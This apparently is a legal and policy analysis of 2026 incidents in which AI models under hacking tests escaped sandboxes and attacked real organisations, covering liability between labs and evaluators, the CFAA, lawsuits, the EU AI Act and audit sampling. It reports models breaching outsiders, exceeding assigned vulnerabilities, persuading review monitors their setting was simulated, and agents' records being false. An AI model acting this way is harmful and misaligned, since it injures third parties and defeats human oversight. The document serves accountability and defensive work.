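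This case is the best reason to doubt Anthropic's July explanation. AISI had not told the models that they were cut off from the internet, yet Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. But AISI cannot say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and the test was flawed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI also did not tell the agents what they must not do online. It had judged the risk of an open connection acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as the models improved.

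AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. The alarm was a general one, not designed for the test, which shows that monitoring network traffic can work even when the content of a hacking test is confusing. AISI cut off access to the models later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons. OpenAI, one of the developers, says AISI did not tell it until 3 August, a day before AISI published its report.

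AISI's report names the models, counts the actions and explains which of AISI's own choices contributed. Irregular's report does little of this. AISI may have disclosed more partly because it had no paying client to protect. It had also made nearly all the important decisions itself, so it had no contractor to blame.

### Who controlled what

| Part of the test | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
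|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Anthropic says the prompt was its own, but Irregular supplied the scenario. The other companies have not said who wrote theirs | AISI |
| Safeguards | The AI company trained the model and agreed to run it with reduced protections | The developers trained the models, and AISI switched off their classifiers |
| Network access | Irregular ran the environment. No published account says who had to confirm that it was sealed | AISI, which chose to allow access |
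| Target name | Irregular | AISI, with no reported clash with a real name |
| Monitoring | Both could review records. Neither caught the incidents as they happened | AISI, through general security monitoring |
| Notification | Anthropic and Google contacted the organisations their models had attacked. OpenAI and Irregular say that the affected parties heard, but not from whom | AISI, working with GitHub, the site where most of the activity took place |

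In Irregular's tests, responsibility is clearest for the target name and the safeguards. Irregular chose a name that belonged to someone else, and the AI companies decided which safeguards to remove. Responsibility for the instructions is harder to divide, because Anthropic set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and Irregular provided the name that led several models to the wrong company.

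Each side could most easily have relied on the other to handle network access and monitoring. In its July account, Anthropic says that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that watching the runs live would have helped. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also admits that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment, and that its own work on monitoring had missed outside evaluations "above all". Anthropic had removed its classifiers and was depending on a network that another company ran.

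That dependence alone does not establish who was legally liable, or who had agreed to check the network. In both letters, Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone at either company had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was supposed to review them. According to Casar, Anthropic's August reply did not address the question.

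## When the law holds a sponsor responsible for its contractor

When an AI model breaks into a company's systems during a contracted test, the victim usually has no contract with anyone involved, so it has to rely on a statute or on tort law, the general law of civil wrongs. Tort law makes a contractor liable for its own carelessness. Holding the sponsor liable takes a further argument, which usually depends on how much the sponsor controlled or what its own staff did. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says several parties hold the records of what happened, and each has its own interest in how people read them.

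### Control and undisclosed principals

In law, an *agent* is a person or company that agrees to act for another, the *principal*, under the principal's control. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that courts often follow, principals are liable for wrongs they authorise. Employers are also liable for other wrongs their employees commit while doing their jobs, including careless acts the employer never approved.

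A contractor can count as an employee for this purpose, whatever the contract calls it, if the principal controls or has the right to control the manner and means of the work. The Kenyan judge who called Meta the moderators' "principal employer" looked at similar facts, but that was an employment case and the appeal court set the ruling aside. An AI company that orders a hacking test and receives a report has bought a result. The company looks more like an employer if its engineers can tell the contractor's staff how to configure the machines and when to halt a run, even if they rarely use that power.

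A principal is normally a party to the contracts that its agent makes with its authority, even if the other side does not know who the principal is, so the other side can sue the principal once it learns the name. The Restatement calls such a principal *undisclosed* if the other side does not know that the agent is acting for anyone, and *unidentified* if the other side knows that the agent is acting for someone but not who it is.

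The freelancers invited to work on Bulba Ice knew that Remotasks had an unnamed client, but they could claim unpaid fees from that client only if Remotasks had hired them on the client's behalf. If a vendor hires freelancers on its own account and sells the finished data, the client is a customer rather than a principal. A contract can also expressly exclude undisclosed principals.

If an agent falsely denies that it has a principal, the other party can cancel the contract if the agent or the principal had reason to know that the other party would have refused to deal with the principal. The child-safety groups that OpenAI's coalition approached were in a similar position, but an endorsement is not normally a contract, and the groups could withdraw theirs anyway.

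Under the Restatement's commentary, a computer program cannot be an agent in this legal sense and is an instrument of whoever uses it. So Anthropic is not liable for Claude in the way an employer is liable for a clerk. A victim has to show that people at Anthropic or Irregular were at fault.

### The independent-contractor rule and its exceptions

A business that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for harm that the contractor's carelessness causes. The usual justification is that the contractor decides how to do the job and can insure against mistakes. In 1937 a Minnesota court remarked that the rule was mainly important "as a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions". The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) states the rule briefly and then lists exceptions at much greater length.

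Some exceptions concern the client's own carelessness. A company can be liable for choosing a contractor without checking that it was competent, or for giving it careless instructions. The contractor's independence is then no defence, because the victim is complaining about something the client did.

A careful client may also be liable for work that is dangerous without special precautions. In the English case *Bower v Peate* (1876), a landowner hired a builder whose excavation undermined the house next door. The builder had promised to support the neighbour's house and to pay for any damage. The court still held the landowner liable, because a person who orders dangerous work cannot escape responsibility by leaving the precautions to someone else.

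Some duties also cannot be delegated. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a car's brakes failed because a garage had repaired them badly three months earlier. The owner had no way of knowing this, but California's Supreme Court held the owner liable for the collision, because car owners remain responsible to other people on the road for their brakes even when they pay a garage to maintain them.

### Parent companies and front organisations

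Even when a sponsor owns or created its intermediary, the law treats each corporation as a separate person. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US government wanted a parent company to help pay for cleaning up a chemical plant that its subsidiary had run in Michigan. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a parent is not liable merely because it owns a subsidiary and supervises it as parent companies normally do.

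The Supreme Court left two ways to hold a parent company liable. Its liability is *derived* from the subsidiary's if a judge disregards the legal separation between the two companies (lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil), usually because the parent has used the subsidiary to commit fraud or a similar wrong. The parent is *directly* liable if its own people ran the part of the operation that caused the harm. One of the parent's managers, who held no post at the subsidiary, had played a large part in the plant's environmental decisions, so the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to examine what he had done.

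Direct liability is usually the better argument against the creator of a front organisation. If OpenAI's own staff had written the coalition's emails, the company would be liable for any unlawful statement in them, and a claimant would not need to prove that the coalition was a sham. Piercing the corporate veil is harder because funding a separate body is lawful and courts look for evidence of abuse, such as mixed bank accounts or an owner who deliberately left the company without money to pay claims.

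The same issue arises in a lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's business (OpenAI Group PBC) and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the business's directors. If the court followed the reasoning in *Bestfoods*, the power to appoint directors would not be enough to hold the foundation responsible, and the state would need evidence of what the foundation itself did.

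### Governments and their proxies

Article 8 of the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) attributes a private group's conduct to a state if the group was acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily.

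International courts have disagreed about how much control makes a sponsor responsible for a group's acts. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels and helped choose their targets. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses of civilians, because nobody had proved that the United States had *effective control* of the operations in which the abuses took place. It did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, including arming the rebels and mining Nicaragua's harbours.

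The appeal judges of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal thought the International Court of Justice's test for state responsibility was too strict. In *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999), they required only *overall control*. A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it supports the group and also helps to plan or coordinate its activity, even if it did not order each act. The International Court of Justice rejected the overall control test for state responsibility in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), and its own stricter test remains the usual one. The strict test lets a government supply money and general aims without being responsible for the details, but the looser test can make it responsible for crimes it neither ordered nor knew about.

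A contractor's acts are often easier to attribute to a state than a rebel group's, because a contract may contain instructions. If Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs told STOIC to run its campaign, as officials alleged, the posts would be attributable to Israel under Article 8, however much control the ministry had over the work. It is less clear that the posts would break international law, which has no settled ban on propaganda from fake accounts.

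The UK AI Security Institute's hacking test needs no such analysis, because what a government body does counts as the state's own conduct.

### A hacking test with two suppliers

Anthropic and Irregular each supplied part of their hacking tests. On the public evidence, Irregular looks like an independent contractor, because it designed its own scenario, ran it on its own machines and served several competing laboratories. A victim would therefore find it hard to hold Anthropic liable as if it were Irregular's employer.

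Irregular's plan to agree each test's setup with the customer should make the tests safer, but the customer would also have more control, and so be more likely to be liable for the contractor's mistakes. A customer that avoided getting involved for this reason would still be liable for its own negligence, and a court might well find that its lack of involvement was negligent.

A claim based on Anthropic's own decisions is more promising. Anthropic removed the classifiers, told the model that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. It would be harder to prove that Anthropic chose Irregular carelessly, because Irregular was a specialist that other leading laboratories also trusted.

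A negligence claim also requires the harm to have been foreseeable, and evidence on this point existed before July. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks models to exploit software vulnerabilities, when its models attacked Hugging Face. Researchers from several universities and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a paper about the benchmark in May. According to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the researchers' tests, but only 120 counted because it had captured the other 90 through vulnerabilities outside its assignment. Using an unassigned vulnerability is a smaller step than leaving the network, but the result still gave developers warning that models under test would not stay within their instructions.

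The exception for dangerous work also fits a hacking test quite well, since such a test threatens outsiders unless somebody seals the network. Strict liability for activities such as blasting, which applies even when everyone is careful, fits less well because reasonable care removes most of the danger from a hacking test but not from blasting. No American statute clearly makes containing an AI test a duty that the developer cannot delegate.

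Irregular could face liability for its choice of name and for running a network with an open connection. It could reply that Anthropic had removed the model's protections. For Mythos 5, it could add that it had no way to correct Anthropic's choice of training exercises.

Both companies could dispute which losses they must pay for. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that local businesses could not sue the owner of a leaking gas storage facility in negligence for lost income, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A hacked company whose losses were mostly investigators' fees and lost time could face the same objection. A company whose records were deleted has a better claim, though courts may disagree about whether data is property. A court could also reduce the damages if the hacked company's weak passwords had let the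 model in.

### Indemnity clauses and a contractor that cannot pay

Companies often deal with these risks through an *indemnity*, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Suppose a victim loses $1 million, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the AI company and 40% to the contractor, which has only $200,000. If each pays only its own share, the company pays $600,000, the contractor pays its $200,000, and the victim is $200,000 short. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole $1 million from the company, which then has to recover what it can from the contractor.

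The table adds indemnities for the full loss. In its second row, the contractor owes the victim $400,000 and the company $600,000, and the calculation assumes an insolvency court divides the $200,000 between them in proportion to what each is owed.

| Rule and indemnity | Victim receives | Company bears | Contractor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its share, no indemnity | $800,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 |
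| Each pays its share, contractor indemnifies company | $680,000 | $480,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several, no indemnity | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several, contractor indemnifies company | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several, company indemnifies contractor | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

An indemnity does not bind the victim, who never agreed to it and keeps the same claims against both parties. But it can still hurt the victim. In the second row, the company competes with the victim for the contractor's last $200,000, which leaves the victim $120,000 worse off than with no indemnity. Under joint and several liability, the contractor's promise changes nothing, because the contractor has no money left to pay the company. Insurance would help everyone, if the policy covers hacking by the insured's own test.

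The rule depends on the state. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, which would make up most of the harm to a hacked business, and holds each defendant liable only for its own share of other damages. Texas generally applies joint and several liability only to a defendant with more than half of the fault, so here only the company could have to pay everything. If the percentages were reversed, a Texas victim could collect only $400,000 from the company and $200,000 from the contractor.

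### Intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) has no doubt that a person who knowingly exploits an unknown vulnerability to enter another organisation's systems commits a crime, but it finds the question more complex when an AI agent does so.

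Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that another part of the Act may offer an answer. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. They argue that a company may be disregarding a known risk if it switches off a powerful model's safeguards, asks it to exploit vulnerabilities and leaves it with restricted internet access.

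The weakness in this argument is that recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, and a company that believed its network was sealed did not mean to enter anyone's computer. The precedents cited by Cohen and colleagues do not solve this. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student who had released a self-copying program on the internet. It spread across university, government and military computers. Morris had not meant to do damage, but he had meant the program to enter other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had damaged a car's system. Porsche had not intended the damage, but it was accused of sending the update on purpose.

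Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) how that attack differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". Morris released his worm deliberately, while OpenAI was trying, however badly, to contain its models.

A prosecutor could look for the intent in the model instead. In Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, Joe Patrice argues that the models were plainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems, and cites a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay proposing that the law judge intent by how a system functions. But he also thinks OpenAI's staff have a very good defence, because they did not tell the models to attack Hugging Face and developers normally remove safeguards for this kind of test. Even if a court accepted that a model had intentions, it would still need a reason to attribute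 them to a company whose staff intended the opposite.

Prosecutors would have a stronger argument in some of the contracted tests. When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company that shared the fictional target's name, it was following instructions that contained that name, so somebody had chosen the target, if only by accident. The staff could respond that they believed the target was imaginary and so did not intend any *unauthorised* access. This defence would probably succeed, and both companies could use it, since Irregular chose the name and Anthropic wrote the instructions. Human intent would be even harder to find behind Mythos 5's malicious package, because nobody had named the company it reached.

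A company that continues after a warning is in a worse legal position. American criminal law can treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A lawsuit described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) alleges that OpenAI took a compromised piece of software offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, and that the Hugging Face break-in followed a few days later. Those dates suggest carelessness, but a prosecutor would need evidence that particular people at OpenAI suspected the models could still get out and chose not to look.

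In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It instructs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order can make prosecution more likely, but it applies to access that is already illegal, and it cannot remove the word "intentionally" from a statute. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they conclude that companies may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier.

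Victims can also sue under the CFAA if they suffer damage or loss, generally of at least $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating a break-in counts toward that amount. They have to prove a violation of the Act, including the intent it requires. The Act bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, so a victim whose main complaint is that a developer trained an unsafe model could lose.

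An appeal involving Amazon and Perplexity may clarify how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Perplexity's browser agent shopped on Amazon for users, and that Amazon says the company failed to disclose this. Perplexity meant its agent to visit the site, so the argument is mostly about permission, which is a separate element of the offence from intent.

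British law has a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. It raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system. The firm also expects the next company in OpenAI's position to find it harder to plead ignorance after so much publicity.

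### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), in force since January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The law does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants may still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that they did not cause it. According to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*, they may also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault. In a contracted test, Anthropic and Irregular could therefore each argue that the other was at fault, though neither could blame Claude.

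AB 316's effect on anti-hacking claims is uncertain. Bot Mutiny describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which says OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. That law requires a defendant to have acted "knowingly". LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from answering that the AI agents did the hacking. OpenAI could reply that it is not using that defence, because a claimant has to prove knowledge in any case. That reply seems right as a reading of the statute, but if it always succeeded, AB 316 would achieve little in hacking cases, which are among the clearest examples of an AI system acting on its own.

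### Lawsuits by December 2026

LASST filed its suit in San Francisco on 29 September. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST had not, to its knowledge, been hacked itself. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he acted because Hugging Face had indicated that it would not sue, and Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face.

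LASST claims the right to sue because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public instead of working on other projects. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim isn't hopeless, but OpenAI can argue that LASST exists to brief people about AI risks. The group is seeking an injunction against unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

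California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, faces fewer obstacles. His suit of 16 November accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. A public nuisance claim does not require proof that anyone intended a break-in. In an earlier case about lead paint, a California court also held that helping to create a nuisance is enough for liability, which could matter if the state ever sued over a test that two companies ran together.

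The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. The more of those incidents OpenAI knew about before July, the more they support the state's claim. The company has called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That description would fit an argument that the attack was unprecedented.

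OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. He was right about who had been sued, but it is not a defence to negligence or nuisance that other laboratories did the same.

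Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the conduct and pay up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum penalty would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, which could make the penalty enormous.

Other states are relying mainly on consumer protection law. Florida's attorney general, who was already suing OpenAI over other matters, asked a court in late September to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Delaware (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*) and Alabama (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*) have subpoenaed the company.

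By early December prosecutors had not announced charges against any company over the 2026 break-ins. The suits over the Hugging Face attack concern a test that OpenAI ran itself, so they are unlikely to settle how a court would divide responsibility between a laboratory and its contractor. They may settle whether a developer owes a duty to strangers while it tests a model. When California Attorney General Bonta announced his subpoena, he said that developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

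### Liability proposals in Congress

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Its chair, Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked for more public reporting of incidents and of how well safeguards work. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge, saying that companies could stop being morally bound. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that senators from both parties supported civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. But the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

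A year earlier, Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, had introduced the AI LEAD Act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when one causes harm. Unlike under the CFAA, victims would not need to show that a developer intended a break-in. But product liability traditionally applies to products that a company sells or distributes, and a laboratory that lends an unreleased model to a testing firm has arguably done neither. A bill aimed at contracted tests would need to expressly cover testing and specify whether the developer, the contractor or both must pay.

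The White House and much of the industry prefer voluntary commitments. One argument for their view is that strict liability could discourage companies from running dangerous tests and leave them knowing less about their models. This worry is serious for tests that cannot be made safe, but weaker for hacking tests, where a developer could greatly reduce its risk of liability by checking that the network is closed. Developers are also better able to pay than the firms they hire. In September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus* said Congress was unlikely to pass any AI safety law before the November elections.

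### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, though it may wait until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg cited anonymous sources, and the Commission has confirmed only that it asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

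The companies' main defence is likely to be that the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who reads it more narrowly. The official said that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

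The Act's wording partly supports both sides. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which seems to favour the Commission, but the Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, not an escape. Article 55 supports the Commission more clearly because it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks from their development as well as their use, and to report serious incidents. A company that already sells such a model in Europe would struggle to argue that Article 55 covers nothing it does before its next release. The exemption also covers only what happens before a model reaches the market, and some of the models that attacked Hugging Face had already been released, according to Above the Law.

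Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties had already applied for a year when the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face attack and the break-ins at Irregular whose dates are public happened before then, so the companies may argue that the Commission cannot punish them for those events. The Commission could answer that any failure to assess the risks properly continued into August.

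Article 55 places its duties on the model's provider, whoever carries out the test. If its reading prevails, the Commission could fine Anthropic for a badly contained test at Irregular, but it could not fine Irregular under the same provision, because Irregular did not provide the model.

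## Records and reports needed to audit a contracted test

A court or regulator can divide the blame between an AI company and its contractor only if somebody kept records of the test. Engineers can often reproduce an ordinary software fault later, but an AI model may act differently each time it gets the same task. Participants in a US government workshop in May named this as an obstacle to investigations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. For example, an Anthropic research model stopped a run by itself, but when Anthropic replayed the end of that run, the model usually carried on. The main evidence is therefore whatever the AI company and its contractor recorded at the time.

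### What an auditor needs and who has it

| Record | Who usually holds it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed scope, including targets, network access and who checks what | Both companies, in the contract, test plan and emails | They may never have written down something both took for granted, and the contract may be confidential |
| Model version and safeguards | The AI company | The company may have deleted an experimental version, and it will guard the model itself as a trade secret |
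| Environment configuration | The evaluator | Staff may have overwritten it, or the real settings may have differed from the file |
| Network logs | The evaluator or its cloud provider | They may have expired, and they may contain other clients' traffic |
| Transcripts | Whichever company ran the software driving the model, and often both | They may contain stolen data, leave out blocked actions, or have been open to tampering |
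| Approvals | The company whose manager gave them | A manager may have approved the test orally, or lawyers may claim the document is privileged |
| Notices to victims, partners and authorities | The sender and the recipient | A phone call leaves no copy, and the victim may want its name withheld |

The model version matters because companies often test models they never release. Two of the four Claude models in the Irregular incidents were an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. An auditor who tested the Opus 4.6 that customers use would be testing a different model. A company can allow an audit and still keep its model secret by preserving the tested version and letting the auditor run it on the company's own machines.

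Inspect Cyber's *Evaluation Configuration* shows what a record of the test environment might look like. Inspect Cyber is the UK AI Security Institute's software for building hacking tests. The designer writes one file describing the task and another describing the test machines, the services on them and how they connect. These files are small and easy to keep, but they record what the designer intended, and a file could describe a sealed network while the real one was open. To check whether the network was sealed, an auditor needs a traffic log or connection test result from the day the hacking test ran.

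The organisation that a model attacked may also have useful logs. Parnes, an executive at a security company, treats them as independent evidence in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026). He lists delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months before somebody detected an incident or gave notice of it. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in. By then, a victim that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had none to compare with Anthropic's account.

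In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The guidance recommends preserving the model, its intermediate versions, the test environment and the network logs, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. It also covers actions that a safeguard rejected. Without a record of those actions, an investigator could mistake a model that tried 50 times to leave the network for one that never tried.

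The agencies also recommend tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that agents cannot access. Investigators of a separate incident found that some of the agents' records were false, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

Companies may be able to withhold approvals and internal reports from an auditor by claiming legal privilege. National Law Review advises companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to keep the reports privileged. This is ordinary advice, but cigarette companies used the same protection to keep research out of court. An auditor does better to ask for the original logs and emails, which generally do not become privileged just because a lawyer reads them later.

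### How Anthropic's first search missed an incident

Before July 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, as it acknowledged in August. In July, it searched the 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents across six runs.

To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. Anthropic says this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident. Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have uncovered that incident, because the January run was not among them.

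An auditor can look for this kind of gap by comparing the evaluator's list of the runs it started with the AI company's list of the sessions its model served. If the evaluator had started 5,000 runs in a month and the company's search covered 4,600, somebody would have to account for the other 400 before anyone read a transcript.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and logs from training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

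The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small number. A scan with an even chance of catching each one would still catch all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the scan, so the scan may have been worse at finding unfamiliar ones.

An AI reviewer can also make the same mistake as the model it is reviewing. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in its tests.

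CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that automated review was more reliable when the reviewer had the intended solution to each task. In a contracted test, the evaluator usually has that solution. In September, Anthropic was still unsure whether uploading a package to a public code library, as Mythos 5 had done, was an intended solution to Irregular's exercise. Irregular's design notes should show whether it was, which would affect how much of the blame belongs to the exercise.

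No outside check of Anthropic's searches appears to have been published by early December. METR's November report on the company was about how much AI speeds up its research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that almost no other developer could have searched on this scale, so smaller companies will probably have to rely on samples.

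### What a random sample can find

Suppose an auditor had read *n* of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random, without knowing that six of them were bad. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad run is approximately

1 − (1 − *n*/141,006)⁶.

With a sample of 1,000 runs, the chance is about 4%. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to sample about 55,400 runs, or 39% of the total. A single run could last more than a day, so people could not realistically read that many.

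This calculation assumes that the reader recognises every bad run. If the reader recognises each one with probability *r*, the chance of finding anything falls to

1 − (1 − *rn*/141,006)⁶.

A reader who recognises half of the bad runs needs to read about 110,800 runs for the same 95% chance. A reader who recognises 30% of them has only an 88% chance, even after reading all 141,006. The second formula also assumes that the reader's mistakes are independent. If every bad run contains the same persuasive argument and the reader accepts it each time, reading more runs will not help.

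A sample that catches one bad run can still miss other incidents. Four of the six bad runs involved the same victim, and the other two incidents each happened in a single run. A sample of 55,400 runs would have about a 13% chance of including all three incidents. Raising that to 95% would take about 137,400 runs, which is nearly all of them. An auditor could therefore report one break-in accurately and leave two other victims uninformed.

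Looking for open networks would be more efficient than looking for attacks. Irregular says models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs even though internet access was switched on, so runs with an open connection were much more common than break-ins. Nobody has published the share of runs that had an open connection. If it had been 1 in 100, checking the network logs of 300 randomly chosen runs would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one. A program could do most of this work, because it would only have to check whether data left the network. But the logs belong to the evaluator, so the AI company or its auditor would need a right to see them.

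### Terms for a testing contract

A commentary in SC Media argues that testing contracts usually cover the individual job, when they should also cover the evaluator's infrastructure. A contract can list every permitted target correctly and still fail if the test environment does not work as both sides expect. The commentary proposes three terms:

- **Configuration receipts.** For each run, the evaluator gives the customer a dated record of the software version, the network access actually in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other customers shared the system, and where to find the stored evidence.
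- **Notice of shared faults.** If the evaluator finds a serious fault in a system that the customer's runs used, it must tell the customer, even if the fault came to light during somebody else's test.
- **A check of past runs.** The customer can ask which of its earlier runs used the faulty setup, and the evaluator must trace them and report the result.

Without receipts documenting each test run, an evaluator may find that its logs have expired, that the testing team never recorded which software version it used, or that someone changed a setting without noting which runs it affected. A promise in the contract that "the environment is isolated" can't replace this evidence, because the customer needs it when that promise turns out to be false.

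Irregular told OpenAI about its break-in two days after hearing from Anthropic, so a duty to give notice would have saved little time in that case. Receipts could have made more difference, because someone would have had to check the network access actually in force to fill them in, and that check could have exposed the open connection in January. A right to have past runs checked would also have entitled each client to an answer about its own tests. Irregular would not tell Martin, a reporter with no contract to rely on, whether other clients were affected.

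A contract should also specify how long each side keeps evidence. The January case suggests at least a year. Keeping everything that long may conflict with privacy law, because some of these transcripts contain data stolen from the victims, which may have to be deleted. One solution is to keep the network logs and configuration for the full period, but store the stolen data separately and delete it once the victim has what it needs. Anthropic took a similar approach to publication, releasing the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions and withholding the others to protect the organisations concerned.

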